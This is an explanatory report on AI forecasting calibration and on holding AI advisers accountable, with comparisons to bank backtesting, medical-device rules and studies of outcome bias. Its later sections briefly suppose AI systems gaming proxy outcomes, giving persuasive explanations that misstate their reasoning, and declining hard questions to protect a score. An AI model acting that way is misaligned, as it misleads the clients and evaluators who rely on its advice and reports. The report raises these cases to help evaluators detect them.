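A law firm has too few cases to train its own forecaster. At 20 closed cases a year, it would need 256 years to collect as many questions as the 5,120 used in *Future-as-Label*. The firm might instead use a model trained on news, if good calibration carries over from one subject to another.

Some evidence suggests that calibration learned in one domain carries over to others. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training also improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it could answer very few of them.

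These tests measure whether a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. A lawyer forecasting a verdict faces a different kind of uncertainty, because the jury could still decide either way even if she knows everything in the file. A model might learn to say when it lacks a fact without learning how often juries believe a nervous witness.

Other studies have found that calibration carries over only partly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one kind of calibration training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.14 on the kind of question used in training. On other kinds, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, which is still large, and the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer information about a model's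 confidence between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and the improvements were highly inconsistent.

A model trained on news questions may partly learn how often such questions resolve yes. In the follow-up to *Future-as-Label*, only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did. Low probabilities make sense for questions about whether something dramatic will happen by a given date, but the same tendency could make forecasts too low for the cases in Goodman-Delahunty's study, in which lawyers met their goals 57% of the time.

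Longer horizons are also a problem. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) found that calibration error generally grew as a model predicted further into a patient's future. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 29 models on disease records from before a vaccine existed. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. They tended to allow for a severe outbreak, which helped in bad seasons but made their forecasts less accurate in the more common mild ones. The result shows that accuracy at short horizons can be a poor guide to accuracy at longer ones, but it is only indirect evidence about models trained on outcomes, because the models tested had not necessarily been trained that way.

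Chandak and colleagues tested predictions about events as late as 2028, but only for contradictions, because the outcomes were not yet known. Training made the predictions more consistent, by 44% on one measure. The studies of hospital notes and company filings used professional records, but each model was trained and tested on the same kind of record. None of these studies scored a model trained on news on a professional's own cases that were slow to resolve. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

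A law firm could still use its closed cases to adjust a general model's probabilities, just as a client can correct for an adviser's known overconfidence. This needs far fewer cases than training does. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested a similar correction on forecasts about three kinds of biological data, and the gains varied by kind. The paper notes that the correction requires representative past outcomes from the field where people will use the model, and may fail if conditions change. The correction barely changed how well the models separated likely results from unlikely ones.

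Banks and large hospital systems have enough records to train AI on their own outcomes, but a developer of a new kind of pension advice would have to train on a surrogate outcome, such as how much clients save in their first year. The system would then learn to raise first-year savings whether or not its clients end up with better pensions.

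## Holding AI advisers accountable for results

To judge whether an AI system's advice was at fault when a client followed it and lost money, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the system predicted, what information it had, what the client did and what happened next. These facts are usually split among several organisations.

| Item to keep | Who usually holds it | Why it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
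| Prediction and its date | Developer | The system gave advice without stating a probability |
| Model version | Developer | The developer updated the model without telling users |
| Inputs | Developer has the prompt, professional has the full file | Privacy rules require deletion, or a web page the system read has changed |
| Advice shown | Professional or client | The software displayed only part of the output |
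| Action taken | Professional or client | The client decided weeks later and told nobody |
| Outcome | Client, hospital, lender or public register | Each uses its own case number |
| Reason for a missing outcome | Often nobody | Nobody had the job of asking |

In the earlier example of the client who settled her lawsuit for $80,000, the developer has the 50% forecast under an account number, and her lawyer has the settlement agreement under her name. The court's public register may show only that the case ended. The lawyer's duty of confidentiality may stop him from telling the developer what she received, and the developer may have deleted the conversation to protect her privacy.

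Software could prevent much of this by attaching a random case number to each piece of advice. The lawyer would keep the list matching numbers to names and later send the developer only the number and the outcome. But this takes time and mainly benefits the developer, so many lawyers would probably do it only if a contract or regulator required it.

The record needs a separate entry for why an outcome is missing, because different gaps call for different corrections. An unfinished lawsuit will have an outcome later, but a refused loan never will. A patient who stops answering the phone may have recovered or died. If all three outcomes are left blank, a reviewer can't tell these cases apart.

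### How bank supervisors test risk models

Banks that trade in financial markets have faced a test of this kind since the 1990s. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, that counts as a breach. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model should average 2.5 breaches.

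The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted the results into three zones. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone for a correct model and for two models that set the limit too low, assuming that breaches on different days are independent.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Breaches on 2% of days | Breaches on 3% of days |
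|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model that breaches twice as often as it should stays green 44% of the time. The Committee found no single cut-off that would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones. It used the yellow zone for results that either kind of model could produce, and told supervisors to ask the bank for more information before acting.

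More breaches generally mean the bank must hold more capital. In later rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the multiplier for calculating that capital is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten or more. A bank could avoid breaches by setting a very high limit, but its capital requirement also rises with the limit, so excessive caution would cost it money too.

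The Committee chose a one-day horizon, even though the capital rules used ten-day losses, because a bank trades so much over ten days that its actual result is a poor measure of the portfolio the model assessed. Even within a day, trading and fees can affect the result. The Committee therefore urged banks to also calculate the profit or loss they would have made if they had left their positions unchanged. The later BIS rules require both calculations and use whichever gives more breaches.

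The second calculation gives a counterfactual outcome, which a bank, unlike a doctor, can work out almost exactly because it knows the day's prices.

Most professions lack several of the features that make the test possible.

| Feature of the bank test | Fields that lack it |
|---|---|
| A numerical forecast, fixed in advance | Much of law, medicine and career advice |
| An outcome for every forecast | Lending, tax and litigation |
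| A result the next day | Lending, litigation, pensions and career advice |
| About 250 comparable results a year | Most individual lawyers and many small clinics |
| A result that the evaluator can recalculate as if nobody had acted | Medicine, psychotherapy and career advice |
| A supervisor who sees the results and can impose a penalty | Weather forecasting and most general-purpose chatbots |

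Consumer lending comes fairly close, since a large bank makes thousands of similar forecasts and keeps good records. But the bank has to wait a year or two to see whether borrowers repay, and it can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A few missing outcomes could make a test like this one inconclusive. Suppose an AI system tells 250 patients that they don't need urgent care, with a predicted rate of no more than 1% needing a hospital within a week. If a clinic finds three who did and can't reach two others, the true count could be anywhere from three to five, so the clinic can't tell whether the system is in the green zone or the yellow one.

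The bank test is also narrow. It counts a loss just over the limit the same as one that ruins the bank. In a financial crisis, one bad day often follows another, so breaches are not independent.

### What the current rules require

American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes outcomes analysis as comparing a model's output with what actually happened. How a bank does this depends partly on "data availability". The guidance includes no specific step for missing outcomes, so it does not require a lender to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.

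The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its advice on vendors is more useful to an evaluator. Even when a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to check the model against outcomes, which does not require seeing how the model works.

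The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that can act on their own). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. By October, American regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit their agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

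In November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's current term for AI. It covers the systems that the April guidance left out, but creates no new requirements. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists, among the measures banks should consider, keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or a supplier changes the model. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight worked. With such records, a bank could show what an agent did and who approved it, but it would still have to link them to repayments to find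 out whether the agent approved the right loans.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because its duties are binding. Under Article 72, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The list of high-risk uses does not include a law firm's advice to a client or ordinary investment advice.

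Article 72 requires data on performance, but not necessarily the final outcome of every case. It contains no rule for estimating missing outcomes, and leaves suppliers to describe their methods in a monitoring plan. The Act requires companies to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, and other laws may require longer. Many loans and lawsuits take more than six months to produce an outcome, so a company that deleted its logs at that minimum could not match them to those outcomes.

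The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer must generally tell the agency within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA can order a study of a particular device after it goes on sale, but no general rule requires manufacturers of AI devices to find out what happened to every patient. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no new duties. Congress excluded from these rules certain software tools whose recommendations a doctor can check independently.

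If nobody connects an injury to the device, the manufacturer has nothing to report, and the missing outcome looks the same as a good one.

### When users stop giving feedback

One hospital's experience suggests that an organisation may get little feedback from its users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the University of Louvain's teaching hospital in Brussels. Clinicians used it inside the hospital's records software, mostly to find information, summarise files and draft notes. They could rate any answer and say what was wrong with it.

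During a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, users rated 47 of the assistant's 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages but rated only 190 of its answers, less than 1%. Griot and colleagues think the pilot volunteers were unusually enthusiastic and that knowing they were in a study made them more responsive. Busy clinicians also had little reason to rate an answer that was good enough.

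The falling response rate makes complaints hard to interpret. Users rated 2.7% of answers negatively in the pilot and, if each message received one answer, about 0.5% in routine use. Yet the negative share of rated answers rose slightly, from 47% to 53%, so a manager who only counted complaints would be too quick to conclude that the assistant had become much more reliable. Neither figure shows how often the assistant was wrong, because users chose which answers to rate.

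Suppose a hospital's AI adviser gives 20,000 answers, and 400 of them (2%) contain a serious error. If clinicians notice half of these errors and report 1% of those they notice, the hospital will receive two complaints. It would also receive two complaints if there were only two errors and clinicians reported both. In the first case, reviewing 400 answers chosen at random would reveal about eight errors, enough to estimate that the error rate is roughly between 1% and 4%.

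Griot and colleagues suggest this kind of random sampling and a second AI model to detect unsafe answers. Both would check the quality of answers, not what happened to patients. The study, by design, collected no clinical outcomes. To learn about outcomes, the hospital would also need to follow up a random sample of patients.

Complaints are still a good way to discover kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for. For example, one physician noticed that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology reports. But even whether a rating is positive or negative can be misleading. One physician rated an answer positively while commenting that it had misreported a surgical procedure.

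Another marked an answer as a hallucination, something the model had made up, because it said the patient's doctors were considering palliative care. This was not in the notes but turned out to be true. Someone checking the answer against the facts would call it correct, even though someone judging how the assistant reached it would call it a serious fault.

### Judging the result or the decision

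Advisers can be judged by what happened (outcome accountability) or by how they reached their advice, given what they could have known (process accountability). The main objection to judging single cases by outcomes is that people find it very hard to ignore luck.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge decisions whose results they knew. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants tended to rate such decisions more highly when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Yet participants who were asked generally felt that they should not consider outcomes.

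Experts make the same mistake. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anaesthetists review cases in which patients were injured. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer should therefore see the file as it stood on the day of the advice, with the outcome hidden.

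Outcomes can still be evidence about an adviser when a reviewer doesn't know how good the adviser's forecasts are. Suppose that half of the advisers who tell clients they have a 90% chance of winning are right, and the other half should have said 60%. If one of these advisers' clients loses, the chance that the adviser is overconfident rises from 50% to 80%. A loss after a forecast of 55% would be much weaker evidence.

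In negligence cases, courts mainly judge how the professional did the work. A professional is negligent only if their work fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. In England, a doctor generally meets the standard by following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, unless a court finds that the practice has no logical basis. A bad result doesn't prove negligence. But a client usually can't win damages unless the result was bad, so a professional whose careless advice turns out well usually isn't held liable.

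The client must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. If the woman who settled for $80,000 sues her lawyer, she will have to persuade a court that competent advice would have left her better off, which depends on a counterfactual outcome that nobody could observe. A dated forecast and the file behind it can't show what would have happened, but without them she may be unable to show even that the advice was careless. The lawyer will usually remain responsible for advice he passes on from an AI system.

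Under product liability law, a developer can be held liable without proof that it was careless. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a client who settled for too little.

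### Why a reviewer needs both

Process accountability can be applied on the day of the advice, and it doesn't punish an adviser for bad luck. It works best when good evidence connects the process to results. Without that evidence, advisers may learn to produce impressive paperwork. An AI system can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any recommendation, and that explanation may not describe how the system reached the recommendation.

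Holding advisers accountable for outcomes leaves them free to find better methods, but it can also encourage them to avoid difficult cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. These adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons and hospitals still appeared to select healthier patients for surgery, and outcomes became worse for sicker ones. A developer under similar pressure could make its system decline hard questions, so an evaluator should count refusals as well as mistakes.

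In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Welton Chang and others randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Earlier experiments, most of them short, had suggested that accountability for outcomes makes people's judgments worse. In the tournament, those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters accountable for both made better forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

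The tournament's questions had clear answers that arrived within months, the conditions under which it is easiest to hold forecasters accountable for outcomes. The result is good evidence for using outcomes where they exist, but it provides little evidence about pension advice, where forecasters would have received no results during the experiment.

Combining accountability for results with review of the process is more practical for AI systems than for most human professionals, who have too few cases for a reliable score. One version of an AI adviser may handle thousands of similar cases, so its developer could be accountable for the pooled results while reviewers judged each disputed case on what the system and the professional knew at the time. A poor pooled score would prompt a closer look at the process, as a yellow result does in banking.

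For years, regulators will have to judge pension or career advice mainly by the process that produced it. They could require the developer to show why its process should lead to good results, for example by citing trials of similar advice, and to keep the forecasts so that someone can check them when the clients retire.
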